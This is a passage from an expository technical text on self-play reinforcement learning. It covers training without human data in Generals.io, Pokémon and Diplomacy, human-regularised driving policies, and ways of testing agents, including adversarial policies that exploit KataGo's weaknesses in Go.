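The 2026 agent started from random parameters and trained only against its current self. Straka and colleagues based its reward only on whether it won or lost. To make wins possible at the start, they placed the two bases between 2 and 6 steps apart. Once the policy won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random, they moved the bases further apart. After five stages, they reached the distances found in real games, between 17 and 28 steps.

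Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The agent then played on the public site for two months and led all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. These totals include 15 later games, the last in September 2026. The agent also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent and lost the other because of a connection failure.

It's tempting to conclude that human games had held the earlier agent back. But the two projects differed in many other ways.

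| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | imitation of 16,320 games | random parameters |
| Reward | result and shaping | result only |
| Opponents | three predecessors | current self |
| Network | convolutional | transformer |
| Simulator | about 3,500 turns a second on 12 processor cores | up to 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics processor |
| Training | 36 hours on one graphics processor | seven days on four newer ones |

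The amount of experience may matter most. The 2026 agent saw about 40 billion turns of play, judging by the batch size and the number of training rounds. Simulating that many at 3,500 turns a second would take more than four months. At that speed, the 2025 agent could have seen only about 450 million turns in 36 hours, roughly one ninetieth as many.

The newer network also received an additional input, a record of how the opponent's total army and territory had changed over the last 512 turns. This history helps a player work out what is happening out of sight. Straka and Schmid had already named limited memory as a weakness of the 2025 agent.

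Straka and colleagues tested several parts of the new method separately. One was parameter averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters:

θ̄<sub>*t*</sub> = 0.999 θ̄<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 0.001 θ<sub>*t*</sub>.

Training continues to update θ, but the finished agent plays with θ̄, an average that reflects roughly the last thousand rounds. The average was weaker than θ at first because it still included the earliest parameters. From round 4,000 on, it was stronger at every test in three long runs, by 65 Elo points on average, and it still led by 32 points at round 39,000. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains skill against opponents that the current policy no longer meets. If so, averaging provides some of the benefit of an opponent pool with almost no extra computation.

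Training only on the turns with the largest advantages helped because it saved time, but the results of individual runs depended on the fraction of turns kept. Keeping 25% gave the best runs, with final ratings above 2,100, but one of the five finished at 1,669, lower than every run that used all the turns. Keeping 50% was more reliable, with ratings between 1,859 and 2,007. Someone who can do only one run might prefer to keep 50%, even though the final agent used 25%.

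Shaping still helped early in training, so it is worth using when compute is limited. Straka and colleagues trained four agents with shaped rewards and four with only the result, with otherwise identical settings. The shaped agents led by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours and about 90 after 48. By then, two of the four pairs were level, while in the other two the shaped agent still led by more than 150 points. The final agent trained on about ten times as much play as these runs. The advantage might have shrunk further over that much training, but no run tested this.

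None of the published runs tested the new method with a supervised start. Such a run, with the same network and training time, would have shown whether human games save computation, limit the final strength, or make no difference in the end. The 2026 agent does show that superhuman play in Generals.io doesn't require human games.

Generals.io is also far easier to explore than StarCraft. It has one kind of unit and fewer than 5,000 choices per turn, and moving the bases closer together makes wins common without changing the rules. In StarCraft, no equally simple change makes skilled use of aircraft common. Designers can also build human knowledge into training without using human games. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without recorded games, but its designers wrote detailed rewards for it, as Straka and colleagues point out.

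### Learning from stored games in Pokémon

A training set can also combine human games with self-play. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* with Metamon, a project that trains agents for competitive Pokémon battles. On each turn, a player either uses one of the active Pokémon's moves or switches to another member of the team. Both players choose at the same time, chance affects many outcomes, and each player has to work out what the other's team can do.

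The website Pokémon Showdown has stored battle logs for more than a decade, but they show only what a spectator saw. A spectator doesn't know either team in full, while each player knows their own, so Grigsby and colleagues had to reconstruct each player's view. They collected everything a battle revealed about a team, filled the gaps using statistics on which Pokémon and moves people use together, and discarded battles with ambiguous events. This produced 475,000 battles, each from both players' points of view.

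Some errors are unavoidable. If the reconstruction gives a player a strong move that the player didn't have, the record will show an expert choosing a worse one for no apparent reason. A log may also leave out a player's choice, for example when a Pokémon was asleep and couldn't act. Grigsby and colleagues filled in these missing choices with an imitation model's predictions.

They then compared imitation with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded games without playing new ones. Most of their versions minimise

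−*w*(*h*, *a*) log π(*a*|*h*),

where *h* summarises the battle so far and *a* is the recorded move. With *w* = 1 for every move, this is imitation. In one of the offline versions, *w* is 1 if a value network estimates that the move was better than the policy's average choice, and 0 otherwise. Another uses *w* = exp(β*A*), where *A* is the estimated advantage and β sets how strongly it counts. If β is 0.5, a move with an advantage of 2 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one.

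The policy still learns only from moves that people played, but it no longer has to copy their mistakes. This suits a collection of games by players of every level. However, the method depends on the value network, and there are no new games to correct the network when it is wrong.

Grigsby and colleagues trained imitation and offline reinforcement learning policies on the same battles, using networks of 15, 50 and 200 million parameters. At every size, the offline policy did better than the imitation policy when each played against a smaller imitation model. Part of the gap came from bad guesses in the reconstructed data. When they filled in the missing choices with a better model, the smallest imitation policy outperformed the largest one trained on the old data, but imitation was still weaker than offline reinforcement learning. The offline policies didn't improve with the new data, presumably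 because they had already learned to ignore many of the bad guesses.

The largest offline policy trained only on human battles had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen player on the public site, depending on which of four generations of the game it was playing. The best human players have estimated chances between 74% and 90%.

Grigsby and colleagues next had their agents play each other and added these battles to the human ones. The policy infers the opponent's team and habits from the battle so far, so the researchers deliberately used unusual teams. Realistic self-play battles could train it to predict that every opponent will play like an earlier version of itself.

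A test with realistic teams supported this concern. After more training on such battles, a policy won 59% to 64% of its games against its predecessor, while a control trained for equally long on the old data won 48% to 54%. But the gains didn't carry over reliably to games against people, and replays suggested that the policy played them as if they were its predecessor.

The final agent learned from about five million battle records, each from one player's point of view, and roughly a fifth of them came from human battles. It ranked in the top 10% of active players, with an estimated 64% to 80% chance of beating a randomly chosen player. Self-play doesn't explain all of this performance, because the agent also had 50,000 newer human battles, better guesses for missing choices and a different way of training the value network. But earlier agents that added only self-play battles to the original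 human ones had already become much stronger against other programs.

Metamon retrains its policy on stored games, whereas policy-gradient self-play updates the policy after each new batch. Reusing old games makes Metamon practical when battles are slow to simulate. The drawback is that the policy can go a long time without being tested in new games.

### Starting games from recorded positions

Human records can help self-play without anyone copying a move from them. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, begin some self-play games from positions that occurred in recorded ones. Each training game draws its starting position from

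*d*<sub>β</sub> = (1 − β) *d*<sub>0</sub> + β *d*<sub>data</sub>,

where *d*<sub>0</sub> is the game's normal start, *d*<sub>data</sub> picks a recorded position at random, and β is the share of games that start from recorded positions. If a StarCraft policy never manages to build aircraft, it can start from positions where a person has already built them, and learn how to use them from its own results.

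Moving the bases closer together in Generals.io works in much the same way, except that the designers have to think of the easier starting positions themselves instead of taking them from recorded games. A policy that starts from recorded positions also avoids some of the players' habits, since it never trains to imitate their moves.

Lanier and colleagues tested the method on small card games, including Kuhn poker and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. They made these games harder to explore by turning every choice of card or bet into a walk across a grid. The player had to reach the right square in 10 or 20 steps, the minimum needed, or forfeit the game. The walks don't change which strategies are best, so the researchers could still calculate exploitability exactly.

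The recorded positions came from 1,000 games by a scripted player that walked correctly but chose its cards and bets at random, so they contained no good strategy to copy. Starting training from these positions made little difference in the original card games, where exploration was easy. With 20-step walks, ordinary self-play learned essentially nothing in Goofspiel, and its exploitability stayed at about 6. Training that started from recorded positions kept improving in both games.

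In games with hidden information, recorded starts can also teach the wrong strategy. Suppose a policy must decide whether to call a bet that may be a bluff. If half the bets in the recorded positions are bluffs, and training always starts from those positions, the policy learns to respond as if half of all bets were bluffs. It will then call far too often against an opponent who bluffs only a fifth of the time. The opponent's training can't correct this, because the bet has already been made when each game begins.

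Lanier and colleagues built a small game to show this problem. When every training game began from a recorded position, exploitability settled above 0.7, while ordinary self-play brought it close to zero. To correct the bias, they used recorded positions for only half the games and gave the network an input marking which kind of start each game had. The network can use most of what it learns, such as how to cross the grid, in both kinds of game, but it can respond to bets differently in each. For real games, the program sets this input to "normal start". The method removed most of the bias and preserved the benefit for exploration.

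The method also needs a simulator that can restore a recorded position completely, including whatever was hidden from the players, so spectator logs like those from Pokémon Showdown wouldn't be enough unless the hidden information was reconstructed. Lanier and colleagues expect the method to beat a supervised start when recordings are scarce and the controls are complicated. They acknowledge that imitation might also have worked well on their simple grids, and their main experiments compare the method only with ordinary self-play.

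### Choosing a start

If a supervised policy already exists, starting from it usually takes the least compute. The main danger is that the policy will lose useful human strategies during self-play before it learns to improve them. A penalty for diverging from the supervised policy can prevent this, as in AlphaStar, but too strong a penalty also preserves the human players' mistakes. When the goal is only to win, it makes sense to repeat the training run with a weaker penalty and play the two resulting policies against each other.

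If there is no supervised policy, it is worth testing whether human records are needed before spending weeks cleaning them. One test is to have two random policies play several thousand games in a fast simulator. If few games produce a winner, a smaller map, a shorter distance or a nearly finished starting position may produce more. If wins become common and the policy keeps improving as these simplifications are removed, random play is a realistic starting point. If wins remain rare, or if the policy learns only one simple plan and none of the others that people use, human games are likely to be worth the work of cleaning them.

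## Keeping human data when the agent must deal with people

AlphaGo Zero and the 2026 Generals.io agent trained without human games, but both played two-player zero-sum games. In a balanced game of this kind, a Nash equilibrium policy doesn't lose on average to anyone, including people it has never played. If there are several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one self-play finds, because all are equally safe. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this guarantee disappears when success depends on cooperation, even with unlimited computing power. Partners can coordinate in many ways, and people may use only a few of them.

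### Which side of the road

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to the left or the right. They pass safely if they choose the same side. Each cell gives the first driver's reward, then the second's.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| First driver keeps right | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |

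Everyone keeping right and everyone keeping left are both Nash equilibria. If self-play starts with a policy that keeps right 52% of the time, keeping right earns an average reward of 0.52 − 0.48 = +0.04 against a copy of that policy, and keeping left earns −0.04. The policy gradient therefore makes keeping right more common, which raises its average reward further. A policy that starts at 48% ends up keeping left for the same reason.

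Either policy finishes with a perfect score against itself, but it scores −1 in a country where people drive on the other side. More self-play won't reveal the problem, because every training partner follows the same convention.

### A penalty for leaving human behaviour

Human-regularised training uses human data to choose between conventions. It starts with a policy ρ that imitates people, then looks for the policy π that maximises

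E[reward] − λ KL(π, ρ).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in R-NaD, and λ is the weight of the penalty. AlphaStar's similar penalty mainly helped it explore, whereas here the purpose is to stay compatible with people. For a single decision, the best policy is

π(*a*) ∝ ρ(*a*) e<sup>*q*(*a*)/λ</sup>,

where *q*(*a*) is the expected reward of action *a*.

Suppose people always keep right, but the imitation policy does so only 90% of the time because its training records contain errors. The table shows which policy self-play settles on with different weights, and how that policy does against a real driver.

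| Weight λ | Share keeping right | Average reward against a driver who keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% or 100% | −1 or +1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04% or almost 100% | about −1 or +1 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | almost +1 |
| 2 | 95.7% | +0.91 |
| Very large | 90% | +0.80 |

With no penalty, the policy's starting point determines which convention it learns. A penalty weight of 0.2 is enough to make an evenly split policy settle on the right, but a policy that starts out keeping right 30% of the time still settles on the left. Above a weight of about 0.36, the policy learns the human convention from any starting point. At 0.5 it also corrects nearly all of the imitation policy's errors, because keeping right gets more reward once its partners keep right too. A very large weight preserves the errors and turns the method back into imitation.

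### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres, which is almost impossible without help from rivals. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's plans from the moves. The game is zero-sum because the scores always add up to 1, but the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't extend to seven players.

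In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 150,000 human games and then continued training it with self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, self-play made the policy stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used no human games to train their agent, DORA. DORA combines self-play with a search one turn ahead and learns from the search's results instead of a policy gradient. In a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players with an average score, corrected for luck, of 78% over 26 games.

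The seven-player results were very different. The researchers put one agent in a game with six copies of another, so an equally good agent would score about 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the opponents, learned from human games and searches one turn ahead.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
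| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA used the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. A difference in skill doesn't easily explain this, because each run would have to be weaker than the other. They may instead have learned incompatible conventions, such as which unit attacks and which supports.

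A developer can run the same test before collecting any human data, by training two policies from different seeds and making them play together. If each policy does badly when placed among copies of the other, the conventions learned in self-play depend partly on chance. Good results are less conclusive, because both runs may have reached the same convention, and people may not use it.

Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 agent, Diplodocus, added to DORA's training a penalty for departing from human play. Its search models players as following the imitation policy to different degrees, set by a weight between 0.0001 and 0.1 for most of the game. If people choose two moves equally often but one is worth an extra percentage point of the final score, a player with a weight of 0.1 favours the better move by only 1.1 to 1, while a player with a weight of 0.0001 almost always chooses it. Diplodocus plans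 for opponents of both kinds but uses the lowest weight itself after the first turn, so it can plan for fairly human behaviour from others while playing mainly to win.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different sets of weights, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. Another program in the tournament, BRBot, had trained to beat copies of the imitation policy and had no penalty on its own play. The rankings cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

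| Program | Games | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that human data helped in games with real people. The tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or that the penalty works better than BRBot's approach. In a larger set of games between programs, though, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so it was roughly average among people despite learning from scratch.

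Starting from human games was less effective than keeping the penalty throughout. Without the penalty, an agent that started with policy and value networks trained on human games became worse at predicting human moves as self-play continued. Diplodocus-High, which kept the penalty, became much stronger while still predicting human moves well.

### Driving without human demonstrations

Drivers have different destinations but need shared expectations about who will yield. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without recordings of people. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, places up to 150 road users on a map, and the policy controls all of them. Training with PPO covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and took under ten days on eight GPUs.

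GIGAFLOW still contains a good deal of human knowledge. The designers wrote rewards for keeping to the lane and driving in the designated direction, with penalties for running red lights. These rewards largely supply the convention that the agents would otherwise have to arrive at through self-play. The simulator also gives each driver different reward weights, so some are cautious and a few drive against traffic. Because drivers can't see each other's weights, the policy has to cope with several styles of driving.

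The trained policy averaged three million kilometres between incidents in self-play. But every other car in that test was driven by a copy of the policy set to prioritise safety, so the figure mostly measures how well the policy interacts with itself.

The policy also set records on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them. On Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, it scored 99.16, up from the previous best of 94.3. The table covers the other two, nuPlan and CARLA, and includes OpenGigaflow, an open reproduction that Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released on 3 December 2026 (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*).

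| Program | Method | nuPlan, traffic that reacts | nuPlan, traffic that doesn't react | CARLA longest6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | self-play | 93.8 | – | 92 ± 2 |
| OpenGigaflow | self-play | 91.8 | 87.5 | 90 ± 4 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.1 | 92.8 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 82.7 | 89.6 | – |
| TF++ Expert | hand-written rules | – | – | 83 ± 1 |

OpenGigaflow comes close to the original GIGAFLOW. It simulates and trains on 1.3 million steps a second with one recent graphics processor, about as many as GIGAFLOW did with eight older ones. Its agents drove about 680,000 kilometres between infractions in self-play. Its nuPlan score falls by more than four points when the other cars stop reacting, while PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner both score higher in that setting. This may be because self-play teaches a car to expect others to make room.

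Driving policies trained by self-play can rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps. The policies caused almost no collisions among copies of themselves, but about ten times as many among cars that followed simple rules, and longer training didn't steadily reduce that number. Distelzweig and colleagues consider GIGAFLOW's varied rewards an effective but resource-intensive remedy. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a 2026 project that used ideas from GIGAFLOW to train a policy for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. That policy also relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation, and it ignored stop signs.

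### Thirty minutes of human driving

*SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and addresses it by anchoring self-play to a large model of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how little human driving data would be enough.

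They first trained an imitation policy on 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes of data. They then trained a new policy from random parameters with PPO, rewarding it with +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A penalty with a weight of 0.075 kept it near the imitation policy. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction, as KL(ρ, π), which mainly discourages the policy from ruling out actions that people take. Training covered 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

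The next table compares this policy with one trained by the same method without the penalty. Each policy controlled a single car in 10,000 new scenes, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The controlled car counts as at fault in a collision if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

| Measure | No demonstrations | 30 minutes of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
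| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the destination without either | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Distance ahead of or behind the human driver | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
| Sideways distance from the human's path | 2.4 m | 1.3 m |

The demonstrations cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and made the driving more human-like, especially in its pace. The policy was no more successful overall, because it left the road more often. At-fault collisions also became milder. Without demonstrations, 23.3% of them changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 2.0% for a human-regularised policy. That policy had only 62 at-fault collisions, so 2.0% is about one crash.

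By itself, the imitation policy reached its destination safely in only 37% of scenes, so most of the final policy's skill must have come from self-play. SMART, a strong imitation model, was trained on Waymo's full set of 500,000 recordings, which is 2,500 times as much human driving. It caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, but its realism score was higher, at 0.755.

The 2,500-fold reduction applies only to demonstrations. For self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues also used road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With the same 30 minutes of demonstrations but only ten scenes for self-play, the at-fault collision rate was 14%. Scene data is cheaper to collect than good demonstrations, but a project without it couldn't expect the same result.

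### Recorded drivers and live ones

None of these driving results involved a live person in another car. A replayed driver follows the recorded path whatever the policy does. It may hit the policy's car when a real driver would have avoided it, which makes the policy look worse than it is. But it never misjudges what the policy's car will do or brakes in surprise, so the test can miss problems that would appear with people.

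A policy can also overfit to replayed drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against recordings, and these policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in the replay test, lower than with human-regularised self-play. But they caused more collisions when driving among copies of themselves, at 0.8% to 1.2%. A low collision rate with recordings is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle drivers who respond to it.

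Rule-driven cars do respond, but mostly by adjusting their speed to the car ahead. In the 200 busiest scenes, 30 minutes of demonstrations reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% with replayed drivers, and from 3.8% to 2.8% with rule-driven ones. The second difference is less than two standard errors. A smaller benefit is unsurprising, because rule-driven cars don't follow all the conventions that people do, but the size of the benefit with real drivers remains unknown. High benchmark scores don't establish it either, since Distelzweig and colleagues found that a program can nearly solve the standard nuPlan test by following its lane and checking for collisions.

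The case for keeping human data is therefore stronger in Diplomacy, where people took part in the test, than in driving, where the measured improvement is large but the test used only recordings of people. A driving version of the Diplomacy tournament would let people control some of the other cars in the simulator without telling them which car the policy was driving. This would test how the policy and real drivers respond to each other without putting anyone at risk.

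## Testing whether the agent has passed the experts

The easiest test of a self-play agent is a match against the supervised policy it started from. A clear win shows that the agent has improved against that opponent, but not that it can beat the experts, because the supervised policy may be weaker than the people it copied. The agent may also have learned to exploit the supervised policy's particular mistakes, which is why AlphaGo's results against Pachi, a program it hadn't trained against, were useful.

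### Ratings within one training run

Developers often track progress by playing saved versions of an agent against each other and converting the results to Elo. But Elo can't represent a cycle, so these ratings can overstate progress.

Suppose a new version beats the old version 76% of the time, and the old version beats an outside program 76% of the time. Each result corresponds to a gap of 200 Elo points, so the new version should be 400 points above the outside program and win about ten games in eleven. But if it improved only by exploiting a weakness specific to the old version, the outside program might beat it 76% of the time. A rating list that includes only the agent's own versions would show a gain of 200 points. If the outside program were added to the list and all three played each other equally often, the gain would disappear.

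KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play much as AlphaZero was, has a rating list based on more than two million games. Its developers acknowledge on its training site that the ratings may be "mildly inflated" because the networks play only each other. They use a variety of networks to reduce the risk of cycles. More games among the same networks would make the ratings more precise, but wouldn't show how well they apply to other opponents.

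### Games against people

Ranked human players provide an outside measure, as they did for the 2026 Generals.io agent on its public ladder. The number of games matters a great deal. If an agent wins a share *p* of *n* games, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the agent wins 70 of 100 games against experts, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 61% to 79%. This corresponds to an Elo lead of about 78 to 230 points over these opponents. The interval assumes that the games are independent, which may not hold if a person learns from earlier games or gets tired.

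The approximation is inaccurate for very short matches and for win rates near 0% or 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is better there because it uses exact binomial probabilities. If an agent wins all 100 games, the interval runs from about 96% to 100%. The agent is then probably at least 570 points stronger, but the match can't show how much more. Handicap games, which give the weaker side a head start, can help.

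In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one when given a two-stone handicap. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had five hours plus extra time for the final game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He avoided fights and concentrated on secure territory. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the handicap at about 17 points and adds that KataGo couldn't calculate during Shin's turns.

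KataGo's one win in three games gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 1% to 91% for its win rate under these conditions. The match shows that the best human player can beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap, but three games are too few to estimate how often with any precision, and the match did not directly test even games.

Human opponents can also leave a weakness unexploited for years. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and its developer already knew that programs of this kind often misjudged large rings of stones. But players apparently didn't use this flaw to beat KataGo until researchers had trained a program to look for weaknesses.

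### Training an opponent to beat the agent

Researchers can search for an agent's weaknesses by freezing it and training a new opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat it. If the adversary wins a share *w* of its games, playing each side equally often, its average reward is 2*w* − 1. The best possible opponent would do at least as well, so the agent's exploitability is at least 2*w* − 1. A win rate of 90% gives a lower bound of 0.8 out of a possible 1.

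An adversary's failure to beat the agent is much weaker evidence than a success, because the adversary may have trained too briefly or converged on a poor strategy. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in tiny games, as they did for tuned policy-gradient methods, but Go has far too many positions for this calculation.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo. Each adversary started with random parameters and used a tree search. The search used KataGo's network to choose moves on KataGo's turns, so the adversary planned for KataGo's likely replies instead of its own. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to its parameters. Since a random player would lose every game to the full program, they began training against early versions of KataGo that played without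 search and moved on to stronger opponents as the adversary improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary created positions where KataGo passed too early and lost under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

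A second adversary, trained against the corrected program with about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, found a weakness that a simple rule couldn't fix. The adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save its stones if it responded in time, but its network underestimates the danger. The network's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

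The adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule, including when KataGo searched heavily.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is already much stronger than the best human players. Its exploitability with that many simulations is at least 0.95. More search helps, but ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each win rate has a margin of error of more than ten points.

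By the usual Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, because it plays ordinary Go badly. The three players form a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it hadn't trained against. In an online comment, lead author Tony Wang noted that winning 3.5% of games against the world's top human player would normally suggest a rating among the top 250 players. But the adversary lost to Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur.

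People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win. Other players used the same idea to beat several more Go programs.

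### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated network running 32 simulations per move, though its true win rate could still have been as high as 7%. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network running 4,096 simulations per move.

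Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

- **Starting from attack positions.** They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of these positions.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** An adversary trained to beat KataGo, KataGo trained against it, and the cycle repeated nine times. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary.
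- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, whose layers combine information from nearby points, with a vision transformer, whose layers can combine information from the whole board at once.

The table gives the best results that they and FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, report for new ring attacks on these networks at 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defended network | Adversary's win rate |
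|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because each adversary was trained differently. The first adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network when that network used 4,096 simulations. Another adversary beat the same network in 91% of games at 512 simulations without using a ring. It set up positions where KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

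The defences did make attacks harder. A new adversary trained against the nine-round network won 81% of its games when the network used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Training the adversary took less than 5% as much computation as training the network, so a successful attack still took relatively little computation unless the network searched heavily.

The nine rounds also show why an adversary's failure is weak evidence that a network is safe. Three of the adversaries did fairly badly against the networks they had trained to beat, but the final adversary beat all of those networks, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had become stuck on poor strategies.

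KataGo's training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. The attacks described here targeted earlier networks, so their win rates don't apply to the new ones. But the new networks need their own adversarial tests, because the 2024 transformer lost games to such attacks.

### Comparing the agent with perfect play

In small games, a solver can calculate the best moves in every position. Developers can then check an agent's moves against the solver's instead of relying on an opponent to punish each mistake.

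Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing a square and everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

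Every position in Chomp is either winning or losing for the player to move. A perfect player in a winning position always leaves the opponent in a losing one. On square boards, a simple strategy does this. The player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copies the opponent's moves on the other arm. The self-play agent chose a correct move on every winning turn in the recorded games on square boards. On other rectangles, where no such simple strategy is known, it often moved from a winning position to one that was winning for the opponent.

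Kong and colleagues also trained agents with help from the oracle, using the loss

*L* = *L*<sub>policy</sub> + *L*<sub>value</sub> + λ*L*<sub>oracle</sub>,

where *L*<sub>oracle</sub> = −Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *q*(*a*|*s*) log *p*(*a*|*s*).

Here *p* is the network's policy, and *q* puts almost all its probability on the oracle's best moves. The first two terms are the usual AlphaZero losses, and the third, weighted by λ, trains the network to imitate a perfect expert. Kong and colleagues didn't change the search or how the agents generated games.

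The table covers 60 complete games for each agent, plus a smaller test on 34 to 56 positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Best moves chosen in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves chosen from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | self-play | 78.5% | 0 | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | with oracle | 84.9% | 0 | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9×10 | self-play | 60.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
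| Chomp 9×10 | with oracle | 94.8% | 34 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11 | self-play | 47.4% | 0 | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11 | with oracle | 100% | 60 | 82.9% |

The Connect Four agents usually made reasonable moves but never played a perfect game. On average, the first mistake came after less than one move without the oracle and after about five with it. Some of these mistakes may not have changed the result, since the solver also gives higher scores to faster wins and slower losses. Chomp has no such ambiguity, and on both rectangular boards the self-play agent's opening move turned a winning position into a losing one in every game.

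The oracle helped most in Chomp, but even the agent that played 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board failed in about one in six random positions. Perfect games from the normal start don't guarantee perfect play in positions those games never reach. An opponent can try to steer the agent into such positions, much as the Go adversaries did.
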